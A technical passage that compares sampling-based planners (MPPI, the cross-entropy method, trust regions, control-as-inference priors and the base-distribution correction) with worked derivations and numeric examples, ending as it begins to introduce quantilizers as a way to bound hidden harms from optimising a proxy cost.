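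The difference between the two rules is easiest to see when the cost is close to linear across the sampled plans. The exact MPPI update then moves the mean by $s/\tau$ standard deviations of the sampling distribution, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' costs. Suppose a car's planner uses $\tau = 5$. On a wide straight, the candidates have similar costs, so $s$ might be 0.5 and the plan would move by 0.1 standard deviations. In a tight bend next to a wall, $s$ might be 5 and the plan would move by a full standard deviation. The KL divergence of the step rises from 0.005 to 0.5 even though $\tau$ has not changed. A planner with the KL radius fixed at 0.5 would move by one standard deviation in both places, using a temperature of 0.5 on the straight and 5 in the bend.

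A fixed radius prevents such growth, but it makes the planner take full-sized steps even when there is almost nothing to gain, because trivial differences in cost are magnified until the step reaches the radius. Blessing, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Constrained Measure Transport in Path Space for Stochastic Optimal Control*, prove a result of this kind for a related method that approaches a fixed target distribution. Each update lands exactly on the boundary as long as the target lies at or beyond the radius.

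Walker and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ on a cartpole with 100 candidates and five inner iterations. Cost was lowest at $\varepsilon = 2$, which allows a move of up to two standard deviations when the covariance stays fixed. Larger values made the updates too aggressive, and smaller ones needed more iterations. When candidates were scarce, the fixed radius mostly gave lower costs than an MPPI-like planner that adjusts its temperature by a rule of thumb. On a second task, backing a truck with a trailer to a target, three inner iterations with the fixed radius beat ten without it. Solving for the temperature added about 20 percent to the computing time.

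This radius, like MPPI's penalty, is centred on the latest sampling distribution, so it does not prevent gradual drift either.

Wang and colleagues limit the density ratio between the new and old sampling distributions instead of its average logarithm. They want to reuse one batch of simulated plans for many small updates, but old samples give poor estimates for a distribution that has moved far away. If the mean moves by $h$ standard deviations, the variance of the density ratio over the old samples is $e^{h^2} - 1$. This is 1.7 for $h = 1$ and 54 for $h = 2$, at which point a few samples dominate every estimate. Engineers who build trust regions into planners mostly want to keep each step short enough that the samples stay informative.

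One of Wang and colleagues' two methods borrows clipping from proximal policy optimization, a successor to TRPO. Clipping removes the incentive to push a sample's density ratio beyond $1 \pm \epsilon$. They point out that the ratio can still go further, because updates that favour other samples can also move it. Their second method adds a quadratic penalty that pulls the ratio back toward 1, and on a simulated four-legged robot it generally kept the ratios closer together. With a target speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot averaged 1.01 under plain MPPI and 1.29 and 1.28 under the two new methods, with almost the same computing time. The new methods reached those speeds by making 100 small updates per batch, where MPPI makes one.

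## The cross-entropy update as selection of the best fraction

CEM comes out of the same mirror-descent rule as MPPI once the loss is changed. Wagener and colleagues replace the exponential utility with a threshold utility, which gives a plan the value 1 if its cost is at most some threshold $b$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is then

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \Pr\nolimits_{\pi_\theta}\big(J(u) \le b\big).$$

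A planner with this loss wants as many candidates as possible to beat $b$ and is indifferent to how far they beat it.

### From a threshold to the elites' moments

CEM adjusts the covariance as well as the mean, so the natural parameters are now $\theta = (\Sigma^{-1}\mu,\, -\tfrac12\Sigma^{-1})$. They multiply the statistics $\phi(u) = (u,\, uu^{\mathsf T})$ in the exponent of the Gaussian density. The derivative of $\log \pi_\theta(u)$ with respect to $\theta$ is $\phi(u) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]$, and the gradient of the loss at the current distribution $\pi$ is therefore

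$$g = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi \mid J \le b].$$

The update minimises $\gamma\langle g, \theta\rangle + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The derivative of the penalty is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]$. Setting the total derivative to zero gives, for the new Gaussian $\pi'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi \mid J \le b].$$

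When the step size $\gamma$ is 1, the update gives no weight to the old distribution. The new Gaussian matches the average $u$ and average $uu^{\mathsf T}$ of the plans that beat the threshold, so it has their mean and covariance. This is line 5 of the CEM procedure.

In practice the planner chooses the threshold $b$ from the candidates' costs, because a threshold fixed in advance could be so low that it rejects nearly every candidate and leaves a very noisy gradient. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) describes the usual rule, which sets $b$ to the cost of, say, the tenth-best of 100 candidates, so that $b$ falls as the candidates improve.

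In *Variational Inference MPC for Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Okada and Taniguchi (2019) write MPPI, CEM and two related optimisers as the same weighted average, each with a different weighting function. CEM's limits follow from the shape of its function, which is flat up to the cut-off and zero beyond it.

### What selection does before the refit

Suppose that exactly a fraction $q$ of the sampling distribution has cost at most $b$. The reweighted distribution is then the distribution of the elites:

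$$\rho(u) = \begin{cases} \pi(u)/q & \text{if } J(u) \le b, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The density ratio $\rho/\pi$ is $1/q$ on the elites and 0 elsewhere. Its logarithm is the same for every plan that $\rho$ can produce, so $\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) = \log(1/q)$ exactly. For $q = 0.1$, the divergence is 2.30, and selection makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as it was, regardless of the cost function or the number of controls in the plan.

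Elites could also carry unequal weights. For any distribution $p$ that produces only elites,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \log(1/q) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \rho),$$

because $\log(p/\pi)$ and $\log(p/\rho)$ differ by the constant $\log(1/q)$. Equal weighting is thus the smallest departure from $\pi$ that excludes all the other plans. The hybrid planners that select elites and then weight them exponentially depart further, and their largest density ratio exceeds $1/q$.

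### What the refit keeps and what it loses

CEM draws its next batch from the refitted Gaussian $\pi'$, not from $\rho$. The identity that splits MPPI's divergence in two carries over, since $\log(\pi'/\pi)$ is now quadratic in $u$ and the two distributions agree on first and second moments. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) = \log(1/q) - \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi') \le \log(1/q).$$

The density ratio can exceed $1/q$ once a Gaussian is fitted to the elites. This is clearest when the planner refits only the mean, as in the cartpole experiments of Wagener and colleagues, which use the threshold loss with a fixed covariance. For a single control $u$ with mean 0, standard deviation 1, cost $J = -u$ and $q = 0.1$, the elites are the controls above 1.28, and their mean is 1.755. The density ratio of a Gaussian with that mean and the old width to the old Gaussian is $e^{1.755u - 1.54}$,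 which is 41 at $u = 3$, about 1,390 at $u = 5$, and grows without limit as $u$ increases.

Suppose that controls above 4 are dangerous. In 100,000 draws, the old Gaussian produces about 3 of them, the elite distribution about 32, and the shifted Gaussian about 1,240, although the shifted Gaussian's KL divergence from the old one is only 1.54. Very few elites are that extreme. The refit adds most of the extreme controls by replacing a truncated tail with a full bell curve.

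If CEM also refits the width on this slope, the new standard deviation is 0.41 because the elites lie close together, and controls above 4 become rarer than before. The density ratio now has a maximum of 15.5, at $u = 2.1$, which is still above the limit of 10 under selection.

The width doesn't always shrink, though. With an obstacle straight ahead, the best tenth of the candidates may be the hardest swerves to either side. If the cost is $-u^2$, the elites are the controls with $|u| > 1.64$, and the refitted Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.1. Its density ratio grows without limit in both directions and is about 7,400 at $u = 5$. The KL divergence is 0.96, less than half the limit of $\log(1/q)$. The refit therefore preserves the limit on the KL divergence, which is an average, but can remove the worst-case limit on the density ratio.

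### Premature convergence on a slope

What happens when CEM repeats its update within one planning call? On the slope $J = -u$, each round looks like the one before on a smaller scale. The exact update moves the mean by 1.755 current standard deviations and multiplies the standard deviation by 0.411:

| Inner iterations | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.755 | 0.411 |
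| 2 | 2.477 | 0.169 |
| 3 | 2.774 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 2.946 | 0.012 |
| no limit | 2.981 | 0 |

The moves form a geometric series that sums to $1.755/(1 - 0.411) \approx 2.98$. The mean cannot move farther than that, however many inner iterations are run, even though the cost keeps falling beyond it. About one draw in 700 from the initial Gaussian already lands past this point.

CEM can also stop early on a slope that ends at a minimum. If the cost is $(u-4)^2$, nearly every candidate lies to the left of the optimum, so CEM ranks the candidates almost exactly as it would on an endless slope. It stops near 2.98, a full initial standard deviation short of the optimum, at a point that isn't a local minimum. Making the cost a hundred times steeper doesn't change this result, because CEM uses only the order of the costs.

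The optimisation literature calls this premature convergence. In *An Analysis of Iterated Density Estimation and Sampling in the UMDAc Algorithm*, Grahl, Minner and Rothlauf study the same cycle of truncation and Gaussian refitting on monotone functions, which model a search still far from an optimum. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) compares this to natural selection, where strong selection uses up variation along the direction of selection, and a population can move only in proportion to the variation it has left.

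Each single update is nevertheless an improvement. By the formula for distributions that produce only elites, now applied to $\pi'$ instead of $\pi$, the smallest divergence that any such distribution can have from $\pi'$ is $-\log \Pr_{\pi'}(J \le b)$. One of these distributions is $\rho$, with divergence $\log(1/q) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$. Hence

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi'}(J \le b) \;\ge\; q\, e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \| \pi)},$$

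a result derived here. On the slope it promises that at least 75 percent of the new candidates beat the old threshold, and the actual share is 87 percent. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2012) proves steady improvement for a wider family of updates that includes this one. The planner stalls because the improvements shrink along with the width.

*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), a tutorial on a related optimiser called CMA-ES, traces the problem to one choice in the covariance formula. CEM measures the elites' spread around their own mean, which is the point that makes the spread smallest. CMA-ES measures it around the old mean, so the distance the mean has just moved counts as spread. In the example above, this would make the new standard deviation 1.80 instead of 0.41. The tutorial illustrates the difference by selecting the best 50 of 150 points on a two-dimensional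 slope. CEM's formula narrows the distribution in the direction of improvement, while CMA-ES's formula widens it.

The figure of 2.98 applies to a single control, or to a longer plan if the planner refits the full covariance from many elites. Many planners refit only a diagonal covariance, which behaves differently. If the cost depends equally on 30 independent controls, selection narrows the distribution only along one direction that combines all 30, so each control's standard deviation falls by just 1.4 percent per update. Three updates then move the plan 5.2 initial standard deviations, compared with 2.8 for a full covariance, and the search remains nearly as wide as when it started.

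A small batch can also make a full refit much worse than the exact calculation. Ten elites span at most nine directions around their mean, so if the plan has 30 controls, a single update leaves the fitted covariance with zero width in at least 21 directions. The KL divergence from the new Gaussian to the old one is then infinite. The limit of $\log(1/q)$, like the limits for MPPI, applies to the exact update.

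### Floors, smoothing and resets

The simplest remedy for the stalled search is a variance floor, a minimum width for the planner's Gaussian. With a floor of one tenth of the initial standard deviation, the single-control search matches the table for its first three updates and then advances 0.18 with every later update. It reaches 4.9 after 15 updates, compared with 26 for a floor equal to the initial width. Once the floor takes effect, the old and new Gaussians have equal widths, so every further update has an unbounded density ratio and the heavy tail returns.

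Smoothing blends the refitted parameters with the old ones. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) gives a reason to want this. The current elites depend heavily on where the planner happened to sample, so they indicate the direction of the optimum better than its position, and jumping all the way to them is hasty. The paper also warns that the effect of smoothing depends on which parameters the planner averages. The difference is large on the slope. In each row below, the planner moves its mean halfway to the elites' mean and averages a different measure of width:

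| Averaged quantity | Standard deviation after one update | Farthest the mean can get |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 2.98 |
| Variance | 0.76 | 3.73 |
| Second moment, $\mathbb{E}[u^2]$ | 1.16 | no limit |

These values are derived here. Averaging standard deviations slows the search without extending it, because it reduces the mean's steps and the rate at which the width shrinks in the same proportion. Averaging variances extends the search to 4.22 at most, however gentle the smoothing. The last row is Wagener and colleagues' rule with $\gamma = 0.5$. The second moment includes the distance between the old mean and the elites, so the Gaussian widens as it moves. On this slope, it widens for every step size below 0.73.

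*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* recommends this last form, under the name IGO-ML, because its result does not depend on the Gaussian's parameterization. Each update also stays closer to the previous distribution, because its target mixes $\pi$ and $\rho$ in the proportions $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, which limits the KL divergence to at most $\gamma\log(1/q)$. But there is now no limit on how far a sequence of updates can move the distribution.

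Pinneri and colleagues' planner resets the width between planning calls. With three unsmoothed inner iterations, a planner that resets could move a single decisive control by 2.77 initial standard deviations in one call. It would then start the next call from there at full width, so these moves can accumulate. Wagener and colleagues' shift operator instead carries each control's width forward with its mean and sets a fresh width only for the last control. Without a floor on the width or smoothing, the controls about to be executed would then have almost no width left, and the planner could hardly respond to anything unexpected.

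### Temperature and elite fraction compared

MPPI's step depends on the spread of the costs, and its general limit of $R/(2\tau)$ requires costs with a finite range. CEM's step has a limit that involves only $q$. Among all sets of plans with probability $q$, the one with the most distant mean is the top fraction $q$ along a single direction, so the linear cost is the worst case. With $\varphi$ the standard normal density and $z$ the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$,

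$$\|\mu' - \mu\| \le \frac{\varphi(z)}{q}$$

for every cost function, bounded or not, and for any number of controls. The table shows how the limits vary with $q$. Its last column is the total distance on a slope with one control and no smoothing.

| Elite fraction $q$ | KL limit, $\log(1/q)$ | Longest step of the mean | Total over all inner iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 2.01 |
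| 1/10 | 2.30 | 1.75 | 2.98 |
| 1/30 | 3.40 | 2.23 | 3.44 |
| 1/100 | 4.61 | 2.67 | 3.87 |

In the earlier driving example, MPPI with $\tau = 5$ moves its plan by 0.1 standard deviations on the straight and by 1 in the bend. CEM with $q = 0.1$ moves the plan by 1.75 standard deviations in both places. To match this, MPPI would need a temperature of 0.28 on the straight and 2.8 in the bend.

Like a planner with a fixed KL radius, CEM therefore takes full-sized steps even for trivial gains, including gains that exist only because the model is slightly wrong. It can also fail to exclude forbidden plans. If only one of a hundred candidates avoids an obstacle and CEM keeps the best ten, nine of those ten hit the obstacle. MPPI with an infinite collision cost gives every plan that collides zero weight.

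*Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence* (Wang, So and colleagues, 2021) connects MPPI and CEM through a family of weights. Plans above a cost threshold get no weight, and a parameter $r$ determines how sharply the weights favour lower-cost plans below it. The weights below the threshold become equal, as in CEM, as $r$ grows, and become MPPI's exponential weights as $r$ approaches 1 with the threshold raised to match. In simulations of five robotic systems, intermediate members of the family achieved lower average cost and less variation in cost than either MPPI or CEM. Because these intermediate members weight plans below the threshold unequally, they can make some plans more than $1/q$ times as likely even before the refit.

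## The variational-inference reading and the choice of prior

The reweighted distribution $\rho \propto \pi\, e^{-J/\tau}$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the sampling distribution $\pi$ as the prior and $e^{-J/\tau}$ as the likelihood. Researchers who treat this as actual Bayesian inference call the approach control as inference. It raises the question of which distribution is the prior, a question the mirror-descent reading can leave open.

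### From costs to probabilities

Honda derives the reading step by step. Introduce an imaginary yes-or-no variable $O$, equal to 1 if a plan is "optimal", and let its probability fall with cost:

$$p(O = 1 \mid u) \propto e^{-J(u)/\tau}.$$

Next, choose a prior $p_0(u)$ over plans, which Honda describes as the controller's default behaviour. Bayes' rule then says how probable each plan is, given that the plan is optimal:

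$$p(u \mid O = 1) = \frac{p_0(u)\, e^{-J(u)/\tau}}{Z}.$$

Nobody ever observes $O$. The planner assumes that it equals 1 and works out which plans would make that likely.

Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. MPPI does this when it refits a Gaussian, minimizing the KL divergence with the posterior as the first argument. Williams and colleagues note that swapping the arguments gives a non-convex problem that needs gradient steps, whose sizes are hard to tune in real time.

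In this framework, what is optimal depends partly on the prior. Honda retells a story from Kappen (2005) about a spider that has to get past a pond with a narrow bridge over it. A sober spider should take the bridge, but a drunk one does better to walk around the pond because its steps scatter too widely. The cost function is the same for both, and only the width of the prior differs.

The literal reading can also go wrong when the model's predictions are uncertain, because Bayes' rule averages the likelihood over the possible outcomes, which favours gambles. Take $\tau = 1$, a plan that costs either 0 or 20 with equal chances, and a plan that always costs 5. The average likelihood of the gamble is 0.5, which is 74 times that of the safe plan. Averaging the costs before taking the exponential instead makes the safe plan 148 times as likely as the gamble. Okada and Taniguchi compared the two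 orders on a simulated running robot, over ten trials each. CEM earned a reward of 5,603 when they averaged the likelihood and 11,843 when they averaged the rewards first. MPPI earned 2,789 and 9,765, respectively. They chose to average the rewards first and call the choice heuristic.

### Variational inference MPC

Okada and Taniguchi's 2019 framework, variational inference MPC, starts from a uniform prior, under which no plan is favoured in advance. The KL penalty then reduces to a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With $\tau_0$ as the weight of this bonus, the planner minimises

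$$\mathbb{E}_p[J] - \tau_0\, \mathrm{Entropy}(p),$$

and the solution is proportional to $e^{-J/\tau_0}$. The planner approaches it by mirror descent. Each iteration adds a penalty $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_j)$ for leaving the current distribution $p_j$. With the exponential likelihood, the update is

$$p_{j+1}(u) \propto p_j(u)^{1-\kappa}\, e^{-J(u)/\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \tau_0 + \beta, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\tau_0}{\tau_0 + \beta}.$$

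The parameter $\lambda$ is an inverse step size, so a larger value means slower progress. The entropy parameter $\kappa$ ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the old distribution each update discards.

MPPI is the case $\kappa = 0$ with $\lambda = \tau$, followed by a Gaussian refit. CEM also has $\kappa = 0$ but uses the threshold utility as its likelihood. The step size then has no effect, because the likelihood is always 0 or 1 and raising it to a power doesn't change it.

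If $\kappa$ is zero, $\tau_0$ is also zero, so the entropy bonus disappears and only the expected cost remains. The expected cost is lowest when all the probability is on the lowest-cost plan. Without a refit, repeated MPPI updates would therefore converge toward the minimum of $J$, and $\lambda$ would control only the speed. If $\kappa$ is positive, the updates have a different fixed point. Setting $p_{j+1} = p_j$ gives $p^{\kappa} \propto e^{-J/\lambda}$, and since $\lambda\kappa = \tau_0$, the fixed point is $p \propto e^{-J/\tau_0}$, the posterior under the uniform prior. That prior limits how concentrated the distribution becomes but favors no region, so the plans can still move to wherever $J$ is low.

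Okada and Taniguchi tested the entropy term on simulated locomotion tasks, using a planner that keeps a mixture of Gaussians so that it can hold distinct plans at once. Going from one Gaussian to five raised rewards significantly, while the entropy term had a smaller effect that varied with the task. Okada and Taniguchi added the term to keep the plans diverse and judged it by reward, so the experiments provide little evidence about its value as a restraint.

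Wang and colleagues, whose family of weights connects MPPI to CEM, obtain the family by changing the penalty. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while the Tsallis divergence averages a power of it:

$$D_r(p \,\|\, p_0) = \frac{1}{r-1}\left(\mathbb{E}_p\left[\left(\frac{p(u)}{p_0(u)}\right)^{r-1}\right] - 1\right).$$

The penalty for a density ratio of 100 is twice that for a ratio of 10 under the logarithm, and eleven times at $r = 2$. As $r$ grows, the penalty falls mainly on the largest ratios, so the weights become more equal and approach those of CEM. Wang and colleagues suggest a zero-mean Gaussian or a uniform distribution as the prior, although their algorithm starts each search from the shifted last plan.

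### Counting the same evidence K times

Bayes' rule allows an old posterior to serve as the next prior, provided that the next batch of evidence is new. Honda's version of MPPI carries over its last solution by centring a Gaussian prior on it. Watson and Peters (2022), in *Inferring Smooth Control*, use the name posterior policy iteration for methods that compute a posterior, fit a distribution to it and use that distribution as the next prior. But the inner iterations of one planning call all use the same state and the same cost function $J$, so sampling new candidates adds no evidence that the planner has not already used.

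The effect is easy to work out if the planner skips the refit and carries $\rho$ itself forward. Each update multiplies the distribution by $e^{-J/\tau}$, so after $K$ of them it is

$$\rho_K(u) \propto \pi(u)\,\big(e^{-J(u)/\tau}\big)^K = \pi(u)\, e^{-J(u)/(\tau/K)}.$$

This is the posterior at temperature $\tau/K$, with the original sampling distribution as the prior. The penalty per unit of KL divergence from that distribution has fallen from $\tau$ to $\tau/K$.

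Suppose a prior gives 99 percent probability to a cautious plan and 1 percent to a risky one, and the risky plan's cost is lower by $\tau$. One update raises the risky plan's probability to 2.7 percent. Repeating the update, with no new information about either plan, raises it to 60 percent after five updates and 99.6 percent after ten.

Watson and Peters point out that $1/\tau$ means different things in different fields. In PAC-Bayes theory, which gives guarantees for learning algorithms that output distributions, it is the size of the dataset. On that reading, making $K$ updates amounts to counting one dataset as $K$ datasets that agree perfectly. In mirror descent, $1/\tau$ is a step size, and $K$ steps of size $1/\tau$ go as far as one step of size $K/\tau$.

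If the temperature changes between iterations, $K/\tau$ becomes $1/\tau_1 + \dots + 1/\tau_K$. A designer who uses an adaptive temperature does not know this sum in advance. One of Watson and Peters' two rules sets the temperature to hold the effective sample size, roughly the number of candidates with significant weight, at a chosen value. If the cost is linear across a large batch and the target is a tenth of the batch size, every update moves the plan about 1.5 standard deviations, however shallow the slope. On a nearly flat cost, this requires a very low temperature, which adds a large term to the sum.

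The Gaussian refit can change the $\tau/K$ result, though not on a linear slope, where $\rho$ is already a Gaussian with the original width. For the quadratic cost from the mirror-descent derivation, with parameters for which one update covers a tenth of the distance to the optimum, ten updates without a refit move the mean 53 percent of the way, while ten MPPI updates move it 65 percent. Watson and Peters' closed-form Gaussian update shows that the exact posterior narrows each time the evidence is counted, which makes it harder to move. MPPI moves farther because it restores the original width after every update. $\tau/K$ therefore understates how far the planner goes on a bowl-shaped cost like this one.

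Applying CEM's likelihood again would have no effect if the threshold were fixed, because a plan that beats the threshold once beats it every time. CEM instead lowers the threshold at each iteration. Without a refit, $K$ rounds would leave the best fraction $q^K$ of the original distribution, which is the best thousandth for $q = 0.1$ and $K = 3$.

Replanning brings some new evidence, since the planner observes where the car has moved, but most of the window stays the same. A given future moment stays inside the window for $H$ replanning steps, so its cost can enter the weights up to $HK$ times before the moment arrives. Watson and Peters compare online planning to state estimation, which means tracking an object from measurements and forecasting where it will go. A tracker uses each radar echo once. If it processed the same echo 90 times, it would treat one reading as 90 independent readings,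 and its prior would have almost no effect. A planner with $H = 30$ and $K = 3$ can likewise count the cost of a single future moment 90 times.

Watson and Peters' own planner retains part of a fixed prior. It draws plans from a Gaussian process, which correlates neighbouring controls so that they change smoothly. When the window slides forward, each new control at the end starts at the prior's mean plus a fraction of the existing plan's deviation from that mean. The fraction shrinks as the correlation fades. The shift leaves controls already in the window at their posterior values. Watson and Peters report smoother control than earlier methods, with comparable performance, from as few as 32 candidates.

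### A correction that keeps the prior fixed

The original information-theoretic derivation of MPPI avoids counting the evidence repeatedly. Williams and colleagues distinguish the planner's sampling distribution from the prior, which they call the base distribution. The base is usually $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$, which represents the system with no commands and only random disturbances. This had a physical meaning on their car, because the steering and throttle servos reach their targets with some random error. The KL divergence from this base to a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ is $\tfrac12 \mu^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so the KL term penalizes control effort.

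Sampling from the base itself would be wasteful, because a good plan may lie far from zero. The planner samples around its last plan instead and uses importance sampling, which reweights draws from one distribution so that their averages match those of another. Let the base be $\pi_0 = \mathcal{N}(m, \Sigma)$, and let the target be the posterior $\rho_0 \propto \pi_0\, e^{-J/\tau}$. The candidates come from $\pi = \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$, so each needs a weight proportional to

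$$\frac{\rho_0(u)}{\pi(u)} \propto e^{-J(u)/\tau}\, \frac{\pi_0(u)}{\pi(u)}.$$

The two Gaussians have the same covariance, so the quadratic terms in $u$ cancel when one takes the logarithm of their ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi_0(u)}{\pi(u)} = \tfrac12 (u-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu) - \tfrac12 (u-m)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(u-m) = -(\mu - m)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}u + \text{constant}.$$

The constant is the same for every candidate and drops out when the weights are normalised. This leaves

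$$w_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{J_i}{\tau} - (\mu - m)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}u^{(i)}\Big).$$

The second term is a correction that lowers the weight of candidates that move further from the base in the direction the plan has already moved. When the plan equals the base ($\mu = m$), the weights are the ordinary ones.

Honda describes the prior as having two equivalent roles, defining the region to search and regularising the answer. The correction separates these roles, so the planner can search anywhere while the target $\rho_0$ depends only on the base, the cost and the temperature. An exact update moves any starting plan to the mean of $\rho_0$, and a second exact update leaves it there. With a finite batch, the first update may fall short, and further iterations bring the plan closer to the same target.

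The limits derived for a single MPPI step therefore become permanent. Replacing $\pi$ with $\pi_0$ in that derivation shows that if the cost has range $R$, exact updates keep the plan within $R/(2\tau)$ standard deviations of the base mean $m$ after any number of inner iterations and replanning steps.

### A linear slope with three kinds of prior

The difference is clearest for a single control with variance $\sigma^2$ and cost $J = -g u$, where $g$ is the slope and the plan starts at zero. Multiplying a Gaussian density by $e^{cu}$ shifts its mean by $c\sigma^2$ and leaves its width unchanged, so each case needs only one line of algebra.

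Without the correction, $c = g/\tau$, so each update adds $\sigma^2 g/\tau$ to the mean. After $K$ updates the plan is at $K\sigma^2 g/\tau$, which is the posterior mean at temperature $\tau/K$.

With the correction and a zero-mean base, $c = g/\tau - \mu/\sigma^2$, so the new mean is $\sigma^2 g/\tau$ regardless of the old mean. Once the plan reaches that value, the two terms in $c$ cancel, all candidates have equal weight, and the search stops.

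Williams and colleagues also allow a partial correction. They move the base mean from zero to $\alpha\mu$, a fraction $\alpha$ of the current plan, which multiplies the correction by $1 - \alpha$. Each update becomes

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \frac{\sigma^2 g}{\tau}, \qquad\text{so that after } K \text{ updates}\qquad \mu = \frac{\sigma^2 g}{\tau}\cdot\frac{1-\alpha^K}{1-\alpha}.$$

For any $\alpha$ below 1, the plan settles at $\sigma^2 g/(\tau(1-\alpha))$. The table uses the earlier steering example, with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.3$, slope $g = 1$ and temperature $\tau = 1.5$, so the first update moves the plan by 0.06.

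| Updates | Fixed prior | Partial, $\alpha = 0.9$ | Partial, $\alpha = 0.99$ | Moving prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 3.57 | 5.40 |
| no limit | 0.06 | 0.60 | 6.00 | no limit |

The plans are identical after one update. At $\alpha = 0.99$ the partial correction has a limit 20 standard deviations from zero, but over the first ten updates it hardly differs from having no correction.

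The same pattern holds for other costs, as derived here. Scaling the correction by $1-\alpha$ raises the density ratio $\pi_0/\pi$ to the power $1-\alpha$. Without a refit, the updates converge to $\pi_0\, e^{-J/(\tau(1-\alpha))}$, the posterior under the fixed base at the lower temperature $\tau(1-\alpha)$. With the refit, if the cost has range $R$, the plan ends up within $R/(2\tau(1-\alpha))$ standard deviations of zero. In Okada and Taniguchi's update, $\kappa$ plays the same role for the uniform prior as $1-\alpha$ does for the Gaussian base.

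### Why planners shrink or drop the correction

With the full correction, the temperature $\tau$ determines both how sharply the weights favour low-cost candidates and how heavily control effort is penalised. Reducing the effort penalty therefore requires lowering $\tau$. Williams and colleagues found that if $\tau$ is too low, nearly all candidates get a weight of zero and the plan jumps between solutions instead of converging. They introduced $\alpha$ to set the two separately, with $\tau(1-\alpha)$ as the penalty coefficient on effort.

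At $\alpha = 0$ the base is the uncontrolled system. At $\alpha = 1$ the correction vanishes and the base is the last plan. Williams and colleagues interpret $\alpha = 1$ as a cost on changing the plan, which is useful for smooth motion, and recommend intermediate values as a compromise between smoothness and low effort. These are reasonable engineering goals, but at $\alpha = 1$ the planner loses its only fixed reference point, the uncontrolled system.

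Many published versions leave out the correction. Li and Chen (2025), in *Unifying Model Predictive Path Integral Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Diffusion Models*, write out three MPPI updates: one without a correction, one with a zero-mean base and one with a general base. They adopt the first, saying that they assume no control prior, because it is more general. The versions with a base require the cost to split into a state-dependent part and a quadratic control term. They then show that the uncorrected update climbs a smoothed version of $-J$. This is again descent on the free energy $F$, which does not involve a base. The long-run objective therefore has no prior, but each update still uses the last plan as its prior.

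Honda's three-step MPPI procedure also has no correction. Okada and Taniguchi lose the correction partway through their derivation, where they start with averages under a uniform prior and then sample from the current Gaussian. To preserve those averages, they would have to divide each weight by the Gaussian's density, but their formula for the mean omits this division. Setting $\kappa = 1$ in their later update would restore the division.

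Dropping the correction also makes planners better at minimising $J$. Suppose a bend requires a steering angle of 0.5, the cost is quadratic around that angle, and one update from zero covers 80 percent of the distance. With a fixed zero-mean prior, the plan settles at 0.4 however long the planner searches. With the moving prior, it reaches 0.48 on the second update and 0.496 on the third.

### What the base distribution anchors the plan to

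A fixed base with the full correction does anchor the plan, but in standard MPPI it holds the plan near zero control, which is not always safe. A car in a fast bend runs off the road if nobody steers, and a robot hand drops what it holds if it stops gripping. In the steering example, strengthening the anchor by raising $\tau$ leaves the car further short of the angle it needs.

The meaning of zero also depends on how the engineer defines the controls. For a robot arm, zero lets the arm fall if the controls are motor torques, but holds it still if they are changes to a target position. The base also does not depend on the state. A Gaussian around "coast straight ahead" is the same distribution on an empty straight as in front of a wall, and only $J$ differs.

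The derivation does not require a zero mean. Williams and colleagues allow any nominal controls $m$, so the base could be centred on a plan that someone has checked and trusts. Much of the literature instead selects priors to make the search more efficient. Honda compares four Gaussian priors on a one-dimensional cost, and the best is narrow and centred on a low-cost region, because its samples land where $J$ is small. Some of the planners he surveys learn the prior from demonstrations or take it from a trained policy, largely for the same reason. A prior chosen for its closeness to the minimum of $J$ reduces the computation needed for planning, but it provides no independent check on a harm that $J$ leaves out.

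## What a quantilizer guarantees, and whether one planning step qualifies

A quantilizer's prior does serve as an independent check on harm. The agent takes a reference distribution that someone trusts, ranks its plans by the proxy, discards all but the top fraction $q$, and acts on one of the remaining plans at random. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a reference distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to perform them. A trading agent built this way would look for profitable trades among those that people make, and would seldom find one that crashes the market.

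### The bound and its proof

Write $\pi_0$ for the reference distribution and $k = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[C]$ for its expected hidden cost. Choose the threshold $b$ so that a fraction $q$ of the reference has proxy cost at most $b$. The quantilizer draws its plan from

$$Q(u) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(u)/q & \text{if } J(u) \le b, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

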